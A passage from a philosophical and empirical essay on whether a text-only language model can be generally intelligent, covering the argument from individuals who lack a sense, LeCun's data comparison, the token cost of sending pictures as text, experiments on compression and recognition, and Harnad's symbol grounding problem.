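All of these cases depend on treating good answers as evidence of intelligence, whatever produced them. Chen and colleagues defend this by pointing out that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They describe rising levels of evidence, from ordinary conversation to expert work to revolutionary discoveries, and say that leading models have reached the expert level. For the conversational level, researchers at their own university reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

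The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a look-up table listing a good answer for every possible input could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because covering every input of just 100 tokens from DeepSeek's list of 129,280 would take about 10⁵¹¹ rows, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. He argues that if an unintelligent thing could give the right answers, then right answers alone don't amount to intelligence. He thinks we can also use what we know about how the answers were produced.

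In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that because engineers built language models and know they work by statistically predicting tokens, this principle already explains the models' behaviour and leaves nothing for intelligence to explain. But a complete neuroscience would also explain human behaviour by its mechanism, and that wouldn't show that people are unintelligent. Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, likens language models to stage magicians, whose methods can only simulate magic, however good the show.

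Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer more testable evidence. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

These objections may be good reasons to doubt that current models are generally intelligent, but they don't show that being text-only is the obstacle, because they apply equally to systems with senses. Maudlin's table could store camera images as easily as sentences, and Feser would make the same objection to a robot.

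### Lacking one sense and lacking all of them

For almost every sense, there are generally intelligent people who lack it. Even people with a rare defect in the PIEZO2 gene, who grow up with very little fine touch and little sense of where their limbs are, can talk, study and reason. So the argument from individuals establishes that no single sense is necessary for general intelligence.

It doesn't follow that a being could lack all the senses together. A person can live without the left kidney or without the right one, but can't live without both unless a machine takes over their work. Written out, with S₁, …, Sₙ for the human senses, the evidence from people is:

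for each i, some generally intelligent being lacks Sᵢ.

The defender of text-only AGI needs something much stronger:

some generally intelligent being lacks S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ.

If general intelligence required at least one sense, every blind, deaf or deafblind person who has learned to converse would meet the requirement, but a text-only system arguably would not.

The word "arguably" is needed because text is a way of receiving information. A defender can say that a language model has one modality, as a deafblind reader of braille has touch, and that one modality is enough. The critic then has to explain what is special about touch, most likely by answering that it brings a person into contact with things, such as the shape of a cup or the heat of a stove, whereas text provides only symbols that somebody else has already chosen.

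David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with several neurological problems, including blindness and Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits deprive anyone of general intelligence. But patients with Korsakoff's syndrome usually had decades of normal memory and perception first. Their cases show what a mind can lose after it has formed, but not whether it could have formed without those abilities.

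### Hawking, the radio alien and the brain in a vat

Hawking's case has the same weakness. Motor neurone disease gradually paralysed him from his early twenties, and he lost his natural voice after an operation in 1985. From then on he produced text and synthetic speech, one selection at a time. His input was never restricted in this way, since he could see diagrams and faces, listen to his students and feel what touched his skin. He had also walked, spoken and handled things for about twenty years before he fell ill. His case shows that an adult can lose nearly all movement without losing any intelligence, but it is not evidence about a mind that has never sensed anything.

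The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is a better example for the defender. Brain damage at birth left him unable to speak and with control over little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead and won Britain's Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987. So a person can be generally intelligent without ever having had skilled movement, which strengthens Chen and colleagues' claim about motor capabilities. However, Nolan could see, hear and feel.

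An alien heard over the radio would normally have a body, senses suited to its planet and some means of building a transmitter. People who readily call it intelligent may be assuming all of this. Maudlin similarly says that we would trust an alien's answers more than a computer's because the alien had presumably evolved, somewhat as we did. Chen and colleagues call their alien "disembodied", which rules out the body but doesn't explain how the alien came to know anything. If we specify that it learned everything from other people's messages, we are describing a language model, and anyone who doubts that language models are intelligent will also doubt that the alien is.

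In philosophers' thought experiments, a brain in a vat usually receives artificial signals that imitate a normal life, so its sensory experience is rich but false. A brain removed from an adult's skull would also have memories of a real life. The version that resembles a text-trained model is a brain grown in the vat that has only ever received written symbols. Nobody has observed such a brain, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to learn to read.

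### Learning language through touch

Deafblind people come closest to the case the argument requires. Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever at about the age of two, along with most of her smell and taste. Samuel Gridley Howe began teaching her in Boston in 1837. He pasted labels with raised letters on everyday objects such as spoons and keys, and let her feel each label with its object. Then he gave her the labels separately, and she learned to place each on the right object. Next he cut the words into single letters for her to arrange. After this she moved on to the manual alphabet, in which one person spells words into another's hand. She learned to converse, write letters and keep a journal.

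Helen Keller was 19 months old when an illness left her deaf and blind. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in 1887 and spelled words into her hand for about a month before Keller grasped that they were names. Keller made the connection at a water pump, when Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. Keller graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books.

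Marie Heurtin, a French girl born deafblind in 1885, learned her first sign at age ten, for a pocketknife she was fond of, and went on to learn language and braille. Her case makes it unlikely that Keller and Bridgman owed their success to what they had seen and heard as infants, as critics sometimes suggest.

Both sides can use these cases. Defenders can point out that fingerspelling and braille deliver language one letter at a time, much as a text interface does, and that Keller got most of her education this way, including what she knew of astronomy and distant countries. Critics can point to how each student started. Howe's labels were attached to real spoons, Sullivan spelled the word while the water was running, and Heurtin had held the knife. A text-trained model never gets the equivalent of this first step. Human cases can't settle whether a model needs it or only a human child does,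 because every human child has some contact with things before learning language.

### Objections by Story and Conner

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for mentioning tasks humans do with their bodies. If humans set the standard, Story says, a disembodied alien might be highly intelligent and still not have general intelligence in this sense, because it would lack core human abilities such as motor control.

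The best reply is that the definition requires only "almost all" human tasks and that Chen and colleagues call it a starting point. Their refined account requires sufficient breadth, with human beings as the clear cases. These include paralysed people, so the account can't require motor control. Their examples of breadth are mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, none of which is a motor skill.

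This saves them from contradiction, but it makes their conclusion depend on which tasks they list. If they had included recognising objects or following a conversation in a noisy room, a text-only system would have had a gap from the start. Feser complains that they never explain what makes a task "cognitive". The omission matters here because the dispute is about whether perception belongs on the list.

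Story's objection is harder to answer when applied to the human species as a whole. If the standard is what humans can do, it includes seeing daylight but not ultraviolet. The octopus comparison counts against defining "general" as "able to do everything", a standard humans also fail, but not against the many definitions that compare a machine with people. A defender might add that people study ultraviolet light with cameras that convert it into visible colours, so a text-only system should be free to use instruments that convert pictures into words. That is a reasonable request, but it changes the question from whether human limits excuse a machine's to what text can convey.

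Will Conner objects that the critics, as he understands them, ask for a body because they think general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, not because they think flesh is special. He also finds the charge of anthropocentrism unfair, because many of the same people readily call some molluscs intelligent. He suspects that the alien and brain-in-a-vat examples show only that *intelligence* is possible without a body, while the claim under discussion is about *general* intelligence.

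We can easily answer the worry about the two terms by changing the example. An alien who could discuss poetry, repair our software and plan a harvest would strike most people as generally intelligent, although they would again be assuming things about its past. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) give the most promising reply to the worry about feedback. They agree with the critics that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and what they stand for, but they hold that a body is only one of the ways to get it.

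Feedback can come as text. A model working at a command line, as GLM-5.3 can, receives an error message when a command fails and can try something else. This answers Conner's objection for a system with tools, but not for a bare model that replies to one question and stops, such as the entity in Chen and colleagues' example that only answers questions.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

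If language captures knowledge about reality, people who have never seen anything should be able to learn from it how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* by comparing 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out by shape.

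Blind and sighted people largely agreed about animals' appearance, except for colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people mainly memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", colour should have been among the things they knew best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that bats are mammals can infer that they have fur.

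Blind and sighted participants did not fully agree even on matters other than colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. A later experiment with gestures and word lists, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, also found that the groups shared much knowledge but differed in the fine detail, especially about animals.

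Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, proposed a different explanation. Words for similar things occur in similar contexts, so a learner who tracked these patterns could learn a good deal about appearance without anyone describing it. A program can do this too, since "lion" appears in contexts more like those of "fur" than those of "feathers". Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) maintained that human learning from language is very different from counting which words occur together. If word patterns carry the information, a language model has access to it in principle, but if people learn about appearance by reasoning from kinds and causes, the model has to reason as well or find some substitute.

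In the 2025 paper *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job (a fairy tale book, for example) but would be useless or distracting on the other (an instruction manual). Colour suits this test because it can't be heard or felt, so blind people must learn about it from language.

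The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers put the objects in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Whose answers | Compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual sighted people | A separate group of 40 sighted people | 0.72 |
| Individual blind people | The same group of 40 | 0.59 |
| Individual sighted people | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
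| Individual blind people | GPT-4 | 0.50 |

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. When asked why, a blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. A sighted participant mentioned the colourful ones at home. GPT-4's explanation for the instruction manual included the words "Most I've seen", which it can only have copied from the way sighted people write.

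GPT-4's colour differences within each pair correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people but at only 0.23 with those of sighted people, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 pairs. Hauptman and colleagues take the whole pattern to mean that people and language models learn about colour from language in partly different ways.

They describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but this is uncertain because GPT-4 could also accept images and OpenAI has never published its training data. The results for blind people don't depend on how GPT-4 was trained.

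Together, the experiments are good evidence that words can teach about more than words, but weaker evidence about text-only systems. The blind participants had spent their lives touching and hearing things, had lived among objects with purposes, and could ask questions about anything they didn't understand. Knowing how something looks also doesn't give a person or system the ability to see it. A blind person may know that school buses are yellow but can't find one in a photograph, and neither can the imagined system.

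### LeCun's comparison of a child's data with a model's

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text contains too little data to produce human-level intelligence. In March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared what a large language model reads with what a young child sees. His estimates were:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.
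- The two optic nerves have about 1 million fibres each, and each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second.
- A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each.

Sixteen thousand hours is 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. Two million fibres at 10 bytes per second each carry 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second, so the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is about 58 times the model's 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a ratio LeCun rounded to 50.

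The result depends heavily on the figure of 10 bytes. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or a little over 1 byte per fibre. At that rate, the child receives about 7 times as much data as the model, rather than about 58 times. In later talks, LeCun used 1 byte per fibre and raised his estimate of the text to nearly 10¹⁴ bytes, which made the two totals about equal. He then argued that a child takes in as much data through the eyes in four years as a model gets from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

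Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, while the writer of a page of text has already selected what matters. LeCun answers that redundancy helps, since a system that learns by predicting its input needs input that is partly predictable. He may be right, but then the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a learner gets out of them.

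Visual data on LeCun's scale can't be required for general intelligence, because children blind from birth receive none of the 10¹⁵ bytes and still become generally intelligent. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli who, at four, understood that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes.

But blind children have other nerves. The auditory nerves have about 30,000 fibres each, and one estimate puts the number of touch fibres in the skin at about 230,000. Nobody has shown that these carry data at the same rate as the optic nerve. Assuming that they do, the totals by the age of four would be as follows, with the model's 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text as the unit:

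| Sense | Fibres | At 10 bytes per second | At 1 byte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2,000,000 | 58 times the text | 5.8 times |
| Touch | 230,000 | 6.6 times | 0.66 times |
| Hearing | 60,000 | 1.7 times | 0.17 times |

At LeCun's original rate, even a deafblind child receives several times as much data as the model, so the counterexample weakens his comparison without overturning it. At the lower rate, a blind child receives slightly less data through touch and hearing combined than the model receives through text. If only quantity mattered, the model should have the advantage. Defenders of LeCun would have to argue that the kind of data matters, and that a child's data has something text lacks. This is a better argument than the one about quantity, but it needs separate evidence.

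Measured in words, however, a language model receives far more input than a child. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, estimates in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that a child hears about 100 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion, or 5,000 times as many. Ng thinks that text on this scale makes up for some of what a model misses by having no senses, though he still calls a world known only through text "impoverished". The difference is also a reason for caution in using children as evidence for what text can do. A blind child manages with a tiny fraction of a model's words, and touch, hearing and the chance to act may be why so few are enough.

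### The conclusion the argument supports

The argument from individuals supports the limited claim that lacking any one human sense, or ordinary movement, doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. The deafblind cases extend this claim to lacking both sight and hearing. Someone who denies that a language model has general intelligence on the grounds that it can't see must therefore explain why Keller's blindness doesn't disqualify her too.

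The human cases don't support the further claim that a system could be generally intelligent with no senses at all, because no one is known to have learned a language without first touching, hearing or seeing the things it describes. The cases don't rule out that claim either, since a machine might learn in ways that no child can. *Six misconceptions about large language models (2026)* describes it as a mistake to treat the lack of a body as proof that a model has no access to meaning, or to treat broad performance as proof of human-like understanding. To argue from Keller's case that a text-only system could be an AGI, a defender needs evidence about text and about the models themselves.

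## What other kinds of data can be sent through text

A text interface can carry a photograph without anyone describing it. A digital picture is a list of numbers, which a program can print as characters. The same is true of a sound recording, a thermometer's readings or the joint angles of a robot arm. Engineers call this serialisation, which means writing a signal as a sequence of symbols. Every digital file is a string of bits, so a program can write any file as text without losing anything.

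Defenders can use this to answer the imagined text-only system's score of zero for vision. Listing a picture's pixel values with a program, unlike describing the picture, requires no judgement about what it contains, so an examiner could enter the picture as text and still leave all the recognising to the system.

A system can receive a signal without being able to use it. If someone reads the 12,288 numbers of a very small colour photograph over the telephone, at one number per second, then after nearly three and a half hours the listener has all the data but probably can't tell that the photograph shows a dog. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that raw pixels are hard to work with partly because a small shift or rotation changes many of the values even though the object is the same. The textbook therefore passes its images through a network already trained on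 pictures, which turns the 12,288 values into 512 more useful ones. A text-only system would have to do the equivalent work itself.

### The cost in tokens

A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 64 by 64 picture needs 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. A second of speech at the common rate of 16 kHz needs 16,000. In the table, each number is assumed to be between 0 and 255 and to take one token, plus another for the space or comma after it. The table compares the totals with a context of one million tokens, the length DeepSeek gives for its V4 models. A model's context is the amount of text it can process at once.

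| Signal | Numbers | Tokens | Share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour picture, 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 2.5% |
| One second of speech at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| One second of 64 by 64 colour video, 24 frames | 294,912 | 589,824 | 59% |
| Colour picture, 1,024 by 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 6,291,456 | 629% |

At this rate, the context holds about 31 seconds of speech, or one square colour picture about 408 pixels wide, leaving no room for a question about it.

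A more compact code doesn't solve the problem. Leaving out the separators would halve the totals, but the large picture would still need three times the available context. A token from DeepSeek's list of 129,280 can carry at most about 17 bits, and the large picture has about 25 million bits, so it would take roughly 1.5 million tokens even with a perfectly efficient code. Compressing the picture first would make it shorter, but well-compressed data look almost random, so the model would lose the regularities it needs to make sense of the picture.

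Sending a picture as text is more practical with some detail removed than with all of it kept. *PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that begins with a palette of up to eight colours and then gives one palette number per pixel. A 64 by 64 picture becomes 4,096 numbers plus a short palette.

Length is also a problem for output. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, tests how well models make pixel art. On canvases larger than 64 pixels, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.1 out of 100 when it could write a drawing program, look at the result and revise it, but 69.1 when it had to write out every pixel in a single reply. On canvases of 32 pixels or less, its scores with the two methods were almost the same. The much weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash, writing out every pixel, completed none of the 14 tasks on canvases of 128 pixels or more.

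### What a verbal description leaves out

The description "A brown dog asleep on a red sofa" takes about ten tokens. Even a 25-token description can carry at most about 425 bits, while the small photograph has 98,304 bits. Most of the missing bits record details no one cares about, such as the exact shade of each patch of sofa, and the description is short because the writer left them out.

The writer of a description usually has to choose what to include before knowing what the reader will need. If a description of a dog doesn't mention a collar, even a very intelligent reader can't tell from it whether the collar has a tag. A system that can ask the describer questions is better off, as a blind person is with a sighted companion, but it still relies on someone else to look.

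A list of pixels, by contrast, omits nothing but leaves all the interpretation to the model. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do this.

### Compressing images and speech with a text model

The best-known experiment is in Google DeepMind's *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models trained mainly on text could predict pictures and speech well enough to compress them.

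They used arithmetic coding, a method that turns predictions into short files. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole sequence. A well-predicted symbol shrinks the interval only a little, so the number needs fewer digits. The file's size in bits is approximately

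−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A symbol predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one predicted with probability 1/256 takes eight. Training teaches a language model to raise these same probabilities, so predicting well is equivalent to compressing well.

Delétang and colleagues cut grey patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and joined the rows of each patch into a string of 2,048 bytes. They also cut audiobook recordings into 2,048-byte pieces. A byte has 256 possible values, but ASCII, the basic character set, has only 128 characters, so they halved each value, converted it to a character, and stored the lost bit separately, counting it in the final size. Each dataset was one gigabyte.

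The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio, and LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
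| FLAC | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, but Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC with either set of figures. It also worked on only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the ordinary compressors in the table could use much more of the file. The small model made the files larger, so training on text isn't enough by itself. Delétang and colleagues attribute the large models' success to their ability to pick up a new pattern from the data they are compressing, and the models' compression did improve as they got further into each piece.

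Chinchilla's training data was web text, code and books. Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some of those web pages contained images or sounds written as text.

The compression figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so someone who had to download the model to decompress a one-gigabyte file would receive about 140 times as much data as the original. Chinchilla is therefore useless for compressing a file of that size, but the figures are still evidence of how well it predicts the data.

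A more serious limit is that a model can compress an image well without recognising anything in it. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and exploiting this can save many bits. Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the right half. The results were less noisy than those from gzip, another ordinary compressor, but still incoherent. The model had to treat each row separately, which made the task harder.

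Researchers have since improved on these compression results, mostly by training models on other kinds of data or giving them more than text as input. *Information Capacity* (2025) distinguishes feeding a language model "pseudo-text", as Delétang and colleagues did, from training the same kind of network directly on images or bytes. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025) reports better compression than the leading methods, but its language model receives visual information about a rough copy of the picture and predicts only the remaining differences. *DualComp* (2025) matches the leading methods on images and text with a far smaller model built for the purpose, and *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) trains its model on audio. These results support the idea that next-token prediction works on many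 kinds of signal, but they add little to the evidence that learning from text prepares a model for them.

### Number sequences and simple control

*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia et al., 2023) tested whether models could continue and improve sequences that weren't language. Most of the models tested came from the GPT-3 family, of which text-davinci-003 performed best.

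In one test, text-davinci-003 had to infer a rule from examples. If "5 3 0" becomes "3 5" and "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", the rule is to swap the first two symbols and drop the third. The model got 75% of such problems right across a range of difficulty. When the researchers replaced the symbols with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, it got 58% right. The model therefore relied partly on the symbols' familiar meanings, but could infer many of the rules without them.

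The researchers then tested the models on signals. Given several periods of a sine wave written as whole numbers from 0 to 100, the larger models continued it almost perfectly. The researchers also guided a robot arm through sweeping a table and recorded its position as seven numbers, about three times a second for 20 to 30 seconds. The models received the first two-thirds of each recording and predicted the rest, and the larger models' predictions were generally closer to the real movement.

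In the control problems, the model also received feedback. One was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The model received the pole's angle and velocity as numbers, along with earlier attempts and their scores. Over many attempts it kept the pole up for longer on average, and text-davinci-003 developed a strategy of pushing the cart back and forth. The model also learned to reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid within 50 attempts.

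All of these signals contain few numbers. The table-sweeping demonstration has between 420 and 630 in total, and each step of CartPole has two, while a single small photograph has 12,288. Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledged that higher-dimensional problems would run into the limits of the context, and that querying a large model for every number was slow and expensive. Performance also depended on tokenization. For example, if the tokenizer turns "8686" into two copies of "86", the model no longer receives the alternating 8s and 6s as separate symbols. Mirchandani and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for use outside a controlled laboratory.

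Later work confirms the results on small problems. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, found that models could produce workable control actions from a prompt alone, though models with access to historical data adapted better when the goal changed. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (2026) used a language model to search for better controller settings based on the scores of earlier ones. On a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 500, the methods it compared averaged between 494.8 and 500. But on three larger problems with a simulated robot called Ant, one of the methods exceeded the model's context limit.

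*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tested models that had to find a goal while receiving only part of the map, as text. Models trained to reason reached the goal consistently across different layouts, without writing programs or using tools. Conventional planning software was still better at finding efficient routes and could offer guarantees that the models couldn't.

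When a multimodal model is available, engineers don't usually send camera pictures as text. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls a robot with no other trained model in between. It receives the robot's state as 26 numbers and the views from three cameras as images. The harness keeps the whole text history but only the latest two frames from each camera.

### Recognising pictures written as text

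Text art is the easiest kind of picture to send through a text interface. In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 pictures that artists had made from ordinary characters and asked models to choose what each one showed from four options. The pictures averaged only about 300 tokens. Three people, each answering 100 questions, averaged 98.33%. GPT-5 did best among the models that received the characters as text. It scored about 20 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the strongest open model, but far below the people.

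Jia and colleagues suspect that tokenization is responsible. A person sees at once which characters stand above one another, but the model receives a single line of tokens, cut at arbitrary places, and has to infer the vertical arrangement. *ASCIIBench* (2025) points out that text art also appears in the training data of text-only models, so even reading it correctly wouldn't show that they can handle an unfamiliar signal.

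Zhang and colleagues ran a test that is closer to real vision. They reduced 100 photographs to eight colours or fewer at three sizes, either with an algorithm or by having GPT-6 Astra redraw them. Each model received only the palette and the grid of numbers and chose among ten answers, so guessing would score 10%.

| Model | All 600 questions | Algorithm's pictures, 16 by 16 | Algorithm's pictures, 64 by 64 |
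|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.2% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.3% | 22% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3% | 20% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.8% | 21% | 17% |
| Seed-2.1 Pro | 16.0% | 15% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.5% | 13% | 8% |

GPT-6 Astra's score is strong evidence that a model can recognise a photograph from typed numbers. The model also did better with larger pictures, so it could use the extra detail. The other models gained little or nothing from larger pictures. A photograph reduced to 16 by 16 pixels may be hard for people to recognise too, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard.

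DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only model in the table that doesn't accept images, was barely better than chance. This suggests models learn to read pictures in text partly by training on real pictures. But V4 Pro is also weaker than GPT-6 Astra in many other ways, and Seed-2.1 Pro, which does accept images, scored only 3.5 points higher than V4 Pro. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with pictures and one without.

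V4 Pro did much better at drawing. Zhang and colleagues asked it for simple icons of 100 objects, and an image-recognition program picked the right label out of 500 for 53% of the drawings, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. So a text-only model can produce a recognisable picture as numbers, even though it can hardly recognise a photograph in the same form.

Hong and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on pixel art with and without access to images. When it could inspect its work only as a grid of characters, its score for new pictures fell slightly, from 82.3 to 80.5, and its score for editing other people's pictures fell more, from 88.0 to 77.8. Its overall score without images, 79.9, was still higher than that of any other model in the main comparison. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for caution about these scores. Ten people with art training had ranked it first when it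 could use images, but they didn't rank the text-only version.

### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

In July 2026, LeCun argued at the RAISE conference that current generative models can't deal with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data such as video, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports. He said that predicting the next word is manageable, but predicting the next video frame pixel by pixel is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. Video generators get around this by inventing plausible details. He concluded that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world".

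LeCun (2024) noted in lecture slides that tokens may represent pieces of images or speech as well as words. His objection concerns the number of possible outcomes. A language model can give every token in its list a probability, but the number of possible 64 by 64 colour frames has nearly 30,000 digits, so no model could list a probability for each.

A model can avoid that list by predicting one colour value at a time from 256 options, just as a language model builds a sentence one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite specialised models from as early as 2016 that generate images this way. Delétang and colleagues show that even a model trained mainly on text can make useful predictions about pixels and sound samples. The claim that such data are out of reach is therefore false if taken literally. The original signal is continuous, but a camera or microphone has already turned it into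 whole numbers.

A better objection is that nobody can predict some details of a video, such as exactly how each leaf of a tree will move in the wind. A model that gives a single best guess tends to produce a blur, and a model that picks one possible outcome will almost certainly pick the wrong one. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the next part of the video and ignores details such as the leaves. He says such models can already detect physically impossible events in videos. He founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop them, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

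Whether invented leaves matter depends on the purpose. In a video game, they only need to look right. *From language models to world models*, published by the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie 2 that generate a playable video game in response to a player's actions. They can do this for one or two minutes, but they can't reproduce a session of several hours and have no long-term reasoning. Genie 2 dates from December 2024, so its successors may do better.

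LeCun wants a model to predict the state of the world after an action, so that a system can choose between actions (Brown University, 2026). The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* adds that he expects the first uses in factories and engines, where a plausible but wrong prediction could be costly. The incoherent halves of Chinchilla's photographs and how briefly the generated games lasted are consistent with his view that small errors and inventions add up. They don't establish that the approach must fail, since longer training or better models might reduce the errors.

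In an interview for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun said that learning from video by prediction had turned out to be much harder than learning from text. If unpredictable detail in video is the reason, the problem affects models that take in video directly as much as text-only ones.

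## What a model can learn about the perceptible world from text alone

Language models train mostly on what people chose to write, and rarely on pictures or sounds typed out as numbers. That writing includes a great deal about how things look, sound and feel. Some philosophers and linguists argue that a system can't learn about those things from writing alone, because words mean nothing to a learner who can connect them only to other words. Others think this argument would also lead to false conclusions, and since 2021 several groups have tested directly how well models match human perception.

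### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult might just manage it, as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, by drawing on a first language and on knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would go round forever from one meaningless string of characters to the next. Harnad thought that the AI programs of his day faced this harder version. His argument runs roughly as follows:

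1. A purely symbolic program combines symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. The shapes are arbitrary. The word "horse" looks nothing like a horse.
3. So the program can connect its symbols only to more symbols.
4. Symbols have a meaning of their own, and not just a meaning for the people who read them, only if something besides symbols connects them to the world.
5. So the symbols in a purely symbolic program have no meaning of their own.

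Harnad's remedy was to build meaning up from the senses. A learner first forms "iconic" representations, which are copies of the patterns that things produce on the sense organs, and uses them to tell one horse from another. It then forms "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate horses from donkeys, giraffes and everything else. The name "horse" attaches to the categorical representation.

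Under this remedy, a learner that has grounded some words in perception can learn the rest of its vocabulary from text alone. Harnad gives the example of a learner that has grounded "horse" and "stripes". It can learn "zebra" from the description "horse" plus "stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it met one.

It isn't obvious that the argument applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was aiming only at symbolic AI. Harnad himself held that neural networks are not symbol systems, and he proposed using them to learn the categories. A language model is a neural network, so the first premise doesn't describe it. But Harnad's networks were to receive sensory input along with names, while a text-trained model receives only tokens, whose numbers are as arbitrary as the shapes of words. A modified version of the third premise still holds,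 because everything such a model can connect with "horse" also arrived as text.

The fourth premise is easier to question. A table of distances between towns contains no picture, but anyone could draw a map from it, though they wouldn't know which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Text contains something like this table if the relations among words follow the same pattern as the relations among things, and finding out whether they do requires measurement.

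### Bender and Koller's octopus

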